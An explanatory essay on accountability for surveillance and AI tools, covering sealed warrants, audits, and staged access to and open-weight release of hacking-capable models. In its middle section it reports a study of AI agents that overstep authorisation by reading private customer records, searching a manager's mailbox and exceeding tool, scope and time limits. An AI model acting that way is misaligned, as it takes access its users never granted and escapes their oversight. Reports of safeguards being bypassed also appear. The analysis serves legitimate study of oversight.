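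Ukani and colleagues built a prototype that helps staff see whether a warrant has changed since the court authorised it. In their tests it identified every altered document. Plate-reader networks need something similar, because a police chief in Prosser can't easily look up a case number from a sheriff's office in Texas.

### Sealed orders and public proofs

Cryptography can make it harder to get data without approval, or to hide the approval afterwards. Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution* describes a design by Kroll, Felten and Boneh for cases where a company holds the data, an investigator wants one record and a court decides:

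1. The court issues an order for the record and publishes a sealed version of it.
2. The sealed order lets the investigator read that record and no others. The company need not learn which record it was.
3. If someone later challenges the order, the court can unseal it and show which record it covered.

The sealed version is public, but nobody can read its contents and the court can't change them. Cryptographers call this a *commitment*. The researchers found their software reasonably fast even for a national set of records.

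A court can still approve a search it should have refused, but the approval leaves lasting evidence. The approver could also be an official instead of a court. Princeton CITP suggests that a senior FBI official could approve a national security letter. The mathematics would work equally well if the approver were Poole's head of legal services, so it can guarantee that somebody approved a search but not that the person was independent.

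In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) sought to let the public check secret orders for data from technology companies. American law enforcement sent Google 27,850 requests for data in 2016. Judges often seal the orders temporarily and then forget to unseal them.

In their design, everyone involved posts to a public ledger whose entries nobody can delete. A judge posts a commitment to each order and the date its seal expires. The investigators post a commitment to their request and a *zero-knowledge argument*, which proves that the request matches an order without revealing either. The company does the same for the data it hands over.

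This would have helped against a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 after forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. No judge would have posted a commitment to the forged orders, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof.

Courts could also publish totals without revealing any judge's figures. Suppose one judge issued 7 orders and another issued 4. The first splits 7 into 20, −31 and 18, and the second splits 4 into −9, 25 and −12. Each judge sends one number to each of three appeals courts. Each court adds the two numbers it received, and the results, 11, −6 and 6, add up to the total of 11 orders. No single court can work out either judge's figure from the numbers it received. The actual design uses twelve appeals courts and a more complex calculation, which can also produce other statistics, such as how many judges ordered data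 from Google more than ten times.

Frankle and colleagues concede that technology alone can't make a log match what happened. They assume judges follow the procedure, and they want judges to check the ledger when investigators present the data as evidence in court. The proofs also show only that investigators stayed within an order. Annapolis police had a court order when they used a phone tracker over $56.77 worth of food, so every proof in this system would have succeeded.

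In 2018 MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where several of the researchers worked, said they were exploring a prototype with federal judges.

Investigators sometimes don't have a suspect to name in an order. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) describes protocols for finding unknown suspects without exposing the records of innocent people. For example, police might learn only which phones had been near each of three robberies. This would partly answer the objection that searching German toll records would expose innocent drivers, but police would still be using the records for a purpose that parliament had ruled out.

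### Leaving the capability out

A plate reader could compare each passing car with a list of stolen vehicles and delete every plate that doesn't match within seconds. Police could still find stolen cars with it, but nobody could use it to find out where a parent's car is parked overnight. But police would also lose the ability to trace a murder suspect's route from last week.

Developers can also build software that never had the unwanted ability. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, tested whether software that estimates age from faces can also identify people. The study compared how well 14 models, including several age estimators and one face recognition model, could determine whether two photographs showed the same person.

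None of the age estimators would make a usable identification system. With the models set to wrongly match 1 per cent of pairs showing different people, the age estimators missed between 27 and 95 per cent of true matches on the easiest set of photographs, while the face recognition model missed 0.23 per cent. At the much stricter setting that American federal identity checks require, the age estimators missed at least 64 per cent, but federal guidelines recommend missing fewer than 5 per cent.

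Marshalkin goes too far in concluding that all the age estimators performed "at or near chance". One of them missed 27 per cent of true matches at the first setting, where random guessing would have missed 99 per cent, so it had clearly learned something about identity. That model belongs to Marshalkin's employer, as the paper discloses. After further training, a system built on it missed 2 per cent of the easy matches, though it still missed 67 per cent when the photographs were decades apart. Leaving a capability out is therefore a matter of degree, and it is less secure if someone else controls the model and can retrain it.

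A narrow tool may also be unjustified. In July 2025 the French data protection regulator objected to cameras that estimated customers' ages in tobacco shops. The cameras processed images locally and stored nothing, but they analysed every customer continuously. The regulator called them neither necessary nor proportionate.

### How the designs cope with different users

| | Honest user | Careless user | Dishonest user | Institution that changes the rules |
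|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose labels | Little extra work, unless the labels are too strict | Blocks many accidental uses | Weak if the software relies on a stated purpose | Can change the labels |
| Case-linked access | Must open a case first | Blocks searches that have no case | Leaves a record that an auditor can check | Can open cases for minor matters |
| Cryptographic approval | Must wait for an order | Limits the search to the record in the order | Can't read the data without an approver | Can appoint a more lenient approver, but can't rewrite old orders |
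| Narrow design | Loses some useful searches | Can't use what isn't there | Can't use what isn't there | Must add the capability, and can't recover deleted data |

All four help with carelessness, which probably causes much of the unintended misuse. An officer who searches 5,800 camera networks to find a car in one school district may have just left the default setting unchanged, and software can easily set a narrower default.

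The designs differ more in how they change the effort and benefit of a search for the official. Labels add almost no effort if the official only has to pick a purpose. A warrant adds hours, which discourages minor searches. Deleting the data removes the benefit because there is nothing left to find.

None of these measures binds an institution for long if its leaders want something else. Meta restricts who may create, attach or remove a label, which stops an individual engineer from reclassifying messages, but the company decides who has those rights. Axon left face recognition out of its cameras for six years and then began testing it.

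Cryptography can at least make it hard to hide a change to a rule. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park propose a way to prove that officials followed a rule even when the rule itself is secret. The government would have to commit to the rule first, so it couldn't write a more convenient one later and backdate it. Under this scheme, the US Department of Homeland Security could still have loosened its limits on face recognition, but there would have been a record of when it loosened them.

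### Auditing 150,000 searches

Most of these designs depend on someone checking the records later. Suppose a police force runs 150,000 searches, about as many as Norfolk's police ran in 16 months, and 1 per cent of them are improper. Suppose also that software for detecting misuse flags 95 per cent of the improper searches and 2 per cent of the proper ones.

| | If 1% are improper | If 0.1% are improper |
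|---|---|---|
| Improper searches | 1,500 | 150 |
| Improper searches flagged | 1,425 | about 143 |
| Proper searches flagged | 2,970 | 2,997 |
| Total flagged | 4,395 | about 3,140 |
| Share of flagged searches that are improper | 32% | 4.5% |

In the first case, the software flags 4,395 searches, and about a third of them are improper. A flag therefore justifies opening the case file, but not disciplining the officer. Flagging still helps auditors a great deal, because only about 44 of 4,395 searches chosen at random would be improper.

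If each review takes 15 minutes, the flagged searches take about 1,100 hours to review, or more than half a working year for one person. The detector achieves little unless someone does these reviews. In the earlier school-residency example, a $1,000 penalty deterred the search only if the chance of getting caught was at least roughly 30 per cent. If someone reviewed every flag and always judged correctly, that chance would be 95 per cent. If the force had time to review only a third of the flags, it would fall to about 32 per cent, which is barely enough to deter the search.

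A sergeant knows the cases and the officers, so could do the reviews quickly, but might be reluctant to accuse a colleague. In a department with fewer than ten officers, the reviewer may well be the chief, and the Institute for Justice's database includes a chief who tracked an ex-girlfriend. A city auditor or state inspector would be more independent, but would need access to confidential case files and enough staff to read them. The best arrangement is probably to have supervisors explain each flagged search and an outsider check a sample of the explanations, including some for the chief's own searches.

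Reviewers also need to look at searches that the software didn't flag, to check whether it catches 95 per cent of improper ones. This is difficult because, in the first case, only 75 of about 145,600 unflagged searches are improper. A random sample of 1,000 would contain, on average, about 0.5 improper searches.

Even a reviewer with the full file may find it hard to decide whether a search was justified. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) sets out questions to help British agencies judge whether automated analysis intrudes too much on privacy. These include questions about the data, the results and how much people will inspect, and they are meant to supplement human authorisation, not replace it. One interviewee called the law "an art not a science". A detector trained on past decisions would also learn the reviewers' mistakes. For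 example, if Buford's supervisors regarded residency checks as proper, the software would learn not to flag them.

### AI agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent can take many steps to complete one request, such as searching files, sending messages and running other programs. The person who made the request may never look at most of them. An agent can therefore widen the use of data even when its user has a proper purpose.

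In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They use the term *authorisation drift* for cases where an agent pursuing its user's goal does more than it is authorised to do, without an attacker telling it to. In their example, a user asks an agent for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record it needs, but the agent also reads private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

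They created 648 tasks in seven areas, including finance, security and office work. Each task had a permitted way to finish it and a tempting shortcut that broke a limit. The limits covered four things:

- data the agent may read
- tools it may use
- the scope of the task, meaning what or whom it may act on
- the time after which it should stop

Cao and colleagues ran 13 models on the tasks in 25,207 runs, including some that compared different agent set-ups. They used fixed rules to detect the drift and another AI model to judge whether the agent had completed the task. The table shows six of the models. Each of its last four columns gives the share of tasks in which a model broke that column's limit in at least one run.

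| Model | Runs that completed the task | Runs with any drift | Data | Tools | Scope | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 54% | 19% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 61% | 57% | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92% | 43% | 43% | 13% | 14% | 13% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 26% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 17% | 10% | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |

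The models that completed the most tasks also drifted the most. Llama-4-Maverick's low drift isn't reassuring, because the model usually failed to do the work at all. Size alone didn't determine drift, since the largest Qwen model drifted less than a much smaller one.

Reading too much data was the most common problem for nearly every model, and it tended to happen in the first half of a run. Agents widened the task or carried on too long more often in the second half. Drift was usually unnecessary, because for 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, at least one model finished without breaking a limit.

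These rates don't show how often agents drift in ordinary work, because Cao and colleagues made the shortcuts attractive and kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took one. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B performed half of those trial runs, which may partly explain why it had the highest drift rate. A person who checked 20 of the tasks found the permitted route workable in only 70 per cent of them. Some limits came from professional norms not stated in the request, so an agent could break one without disobeying an instruction. The study included no models from OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic has since released newer models than the Claude model it tested.

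Even so, the results are a good reason not to rely on an agent alone to keep to a purpose. An agent looking for a stolen car might also look up the owner's relatives because they could be useful, without any official having decided to extend the search.

Making the agent plan its work first was not a satisfactory remedy, because a useful safeguard has to prevent extra steps without blocking necessary ones. In one set-up, drift by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 61 to 8 per cent of runs, but among the runs without drift, the share in which it completed the task fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

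### Permissions for models and agents

*Role-based access* gives permissions to jobs instead of individuals. A records clerk's account might show addresses, while a detective's account can also search license plates. This is difficult to apply to a language model trained on everyone's files, because the software can't lock one learned fact the way it can lock a row in a database.

A department can avoid the problem by keeping restricted files out of the training data. When someone asks a question, the system fetches documents and checks that person's permissions before passing them to the model. If the department trains a model on restricted files, it can follow Meta's rule and restrict the model as tightly as the data. This is safer but cruder, because a clerk who isn't cleared for those files loses access to the whole model. A developer could instead train the model to answer each role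 differently, but the limit would depend on the model's behaviour, and the drift results are a reason not to rely on that alone.

Limits on an agent need to cover more than data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* divides an agent's authority into rights to use data, draw inferences, use tools and take actions (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026). In the stolen-car case, software could let the agent search one plate and alert an officer, but not use face recognition or put the owner on a watchlist. The software could also cancel these permissions when the police find the car.

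A separate program should enforce such limits each time the agent tries to use a tool, so that they hold even if the agent misjudges its task. Inferences are harder to control. Software can block a search for someone's home address, but an agent may be able to infer the address from data it is allowed to read.

In practice, an agent that drifts from its purpose is more like a careless employee than a dishonest one, so it is easier to restrain. It can also work under much tighter limits than an officer with a permanent login, because software can issue new permissions for each case. But the department still decides what those permissions allow, so a school police force could authorise its agent to check where every pupil lives.

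## What changes when the capability is a general-purpose model?

A school's AI agent would probably run on a *general-purpose model*, an AI model that can do many kinds of task, so its user decides what to use it for. Suppose the school gives the model its application forms and asks which families probably live outside the catchment area. The model could compare the addresses with emergency contacts, bus passes and sick notes. The school would not need a plate reader, a federal grant or a new legal power, and it might already use the same model to write its newsletter.

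Older tools have some limits built in. A camera network records only the cars that pass its cameras, and live face scanning finds only people on a watchlist. Somebody usually had to explain what such a tool was for before a police force could buy it, even if officers later used it for something else. But the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything the model will do, and training a model to be good at one thing often makes it good at others. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the model Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding security flaws as a direct result of its general skill with code.

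Function creep is hard to identify in a general-purpose model. Koops defines it as a change in a system's "proper" activity, but a model that writes newsletters and checks addresses has no proper activity to compare with. Downward migration to less accountable users is easier to recognise, because observers can still ask who is using the model, for what purpose, and under what oversight.

A general-purpose model is also hard to restrict by purpose. As with a plate search, you can't tell from the request alone why someone is making it. A web browser's maker and a thief would both ask a model to find the browser's flaws. AI companies have therefore begun to rely more on *staged access*, giving a capability first to vetted users and to others later or never.

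### Who got the hacking models first

The clearest current case is AI that finds flaws in software and writes *exploits*, which are programs that use those flaws to break into computers. Defenders need this ability too, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and an exploit proves the flaw is real.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies access to Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public (Nolan, 2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

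Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2 June 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

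OpenAI gave more people access sooner. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed verification checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The most permissive version went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in place by May.

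| Version | Who may use it | What it does when asked for an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Refuses, or offers a safer check |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Writes one for testing in the user's own environment |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, with stronger checks on users and accounts | Also tests it on a live system, for authorised work |

OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at hacking than ordinary GPT-5.5, because the extra training mainly made it refuse fewer requests. So the public already had a model with most of the same skill, and only its refusals kept people from using it for hacking.

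Anthropic took the same approach on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Separate AI systems check requests to Fable 5 and pass any that concern hacking to a weaker model. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the restrictions on hacking. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had.

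The work may have been nearly finished by then. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. But Anthropic both built the safeguards and decided when they were good enough.

### What the companies can see

Both companies run these models on computers they control or can monitor, so they can check on users after giving them access. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, and logs each time an employee views it. This is a much stronger check than Anthropic had under its defence contract, where it could not see what users typed.

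OpenAI monitors for misuse and asks what a customer plans to do with the most permissive version. Botcrawl reported that it may also limit that version where it can't see the user, the setting or the purpose. Since June it has required individuals with the most permissive access to protect their accounts against stolen passwords. That would not stop a user from deliberately sharing a login, as some American police officers did with immigration agents.

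The drawback of this monitoring is that honest customers have to let a supplier keep their confidential work. In September, Anthropic introduced an option that it says is as private as keeping no data but still lets it police misuse (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)).

A supplier can also switch off a model it hosts. The US government once used export control rules to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied and later restored access to both.

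### An open-weight rival arrives

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, or *weights*, and run it without the developer's involvement. Z.ai used staged access too, giving the model only to trusted partners at first, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

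In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The public could download the first open-weight model of that class, GLM-5.3, by early September, about three months after that forecast and about five months after Anthropic's first partners got Mythos Preview.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build exploits, and that simple techniques often got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn about open models because it sells closed ones, but the test results were close. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

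The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading closed models still did better.

### Why followers catch up and leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two simultaneous effects of better chips and algorithms, which let developers get more out of each dollar they spend on computing. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford a model with a given capability. The *performance effect* is that every developer can build a better model for the same money, so the richest ones reach new capabilities first.

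Suppose it costs $1 billion to train the first model with some new capability, and the cost then halves every six months. A leading company can spend $1 billion on a model, a second company $125 million and a university $1 million. If their budgets stay the same, the delay before a follower can train its own version is

delay = h × log₂(L / F)

where h is the halving time, L is the leader's budget and F is the follower's. For the second company this is 6 × log₂(8), or 18 months.

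| Months since the first model | Cost of the capability | Who can afford to train it | Computing the leader's $1 billion buys, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Leader | 1 times |
| 6 | $500 million | Leader | 2 times |
| 12 | $250 million | Leader | 4 times |
| 18 | $125 million | Leader and second company | 8 times |
| 60 | About $1 million | All three | About 1,000 times |

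By the time the second company catches up, the leader can train a model with eight times as much effective computing, and may have found capabilities that nobody else has. That gives the leader a chance to warn others about a dangerous capability and prepare for it.

On these numbers, the university has to wait five years to train its own model. But if the second company publishes its weights after 18 months, the university can use the capability then, because running a model costs far less than training one. For everyone who can't afford the training, the delay depends on the most capable developer willing to publish its weights.

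Followers can also save money through *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Forkast, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, public access to a closed model can shorten the delay before an open-weight model matches it. Anthropic tries to prevent distillation by sending suspected distillation requests to a weaker model.

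### How long is the delay now?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on an index of general ability. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the delay had grown to 93 days only because 29 more days had passed.

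| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability (Raschka) | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model (Raschka) | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.3, hacking skills only (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The last two figures come from the research group Epoch AI. Its separate measure of hacking skills, described in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, matters more here than its general one. *How far behind are open models?* found that the delay also depends on the tests used, at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for tests they have already seen.

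Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview two months before the public got Fable 5. The head start can therefore be a few months longer than the time between public releases.

Even so, it is short by the standards of lawmaking. The British government took almost nine months just to reply to its consultation on face recognition.

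### Removing the skill before release

Moonshot tried to make its open-weight model less useful to attackers. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company saw the model's hacking ability rise during training and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage. For the public version, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

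Moonshot then tested the models on real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

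This comparison is useful because developers rarely publish one. It suggests that removing the obvious material doesn't remove much of the skill, presumably because a model that understands complex software well enough to repair it can also find ways to break it. Leaving a capability out worked much better for the software that estimates age from faces, which does only one task.

Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent, so an attacker who wanted a more skilled model than Kimi could download that one instead. Moonshot says it does not want open weights to extend what the most capable models can do in hacking, a rule that in effect preserves a head start for defenders. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but it did not claim to have made the model harmless.

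### The case for wide access

Far more people need to defend software than any company has vetted. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted about 200 organisations by June. Moonshot argues that open access helps people who maintain old code that seldom gets a security review. These maintainers might never be included in a list of organisations whose failure could affect 100 million people.

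Small institutions gain in other ways. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a small model that runs on a phone without a signal. Researchers can examine a downloaded model's parameters and repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so that no supplier stores its questions for 30 days.

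The first question in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture, was who should control a technology as powerful as language models. Staged access gives much of that control to a few companies and the government that regulates them. With Mythos 5, Anthropic chose its partners and consulted the US government about expanding access. The first group included several of the world's richest companies, which could protect their products months before smaller competitors could.

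Lambert also doubts that open weights have done the damage people feared. By 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and Lambert argued that this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and attackers don't usually announce which software they used.

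### What nobody can do after a download

The main reply is that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, as Constantin notes. Users can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on computers with no internet connection. The order that briefly took Fable 5 offline would not have affected those copies.

The developer of a downloaded model also has no log of how people use it. Outsiders could expose improper plate searches because the software had logged them. If a police officer, or anyone else, misused a downloaded model on a private computer, there might be no record for a reporter to request. The lack of records makes it harder to learn whether open models are causing harm, which is a problem for both sides of the argument.

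A model's size is a partial check on misuse. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary laptop to run, so many people will use the model through a company that hosts it. That company can keep logs and close accounts. But the users who most need watching, criminal groups and governments with the money to buy their own machines, can run the model without a hosting company.

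Whether the benefits to defenders and small institutions outweigh the loss of control depends on the capability. A model that speaks te reo Māori doesn't need staged access, but one that can break into most computers probably does, at least until the computers' owners have had time to patch them.

### What a head start is good for

The first partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months. Anthropic said the bottleneck had then shifted from finding flaws to checking them, reporting them to the people responsible and getting them fixed.

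The fix must also reach users before attackers can study it, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. A five-month head start therefore helps a hospital that installs updates twice a year much less than it helps a company that installs them overnight.

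Surveillance is a harder case, because people can't install an update that stops software from recognising their faces. A delay protects the public only if legislators, courts or councils use the time to make rules, which they can't do unless they know about the capability. With phone trackers, the FBI's secrecy agreements kept them from using years of that time.

Rules made during a delay will last longer if they govern data and officials rather than the model. Once a model is public, a government can no longer control who has it, but it can still decide which records its own staff may put into it. Germany's ban on using toll records to investigate crime applies whatever software the police use.
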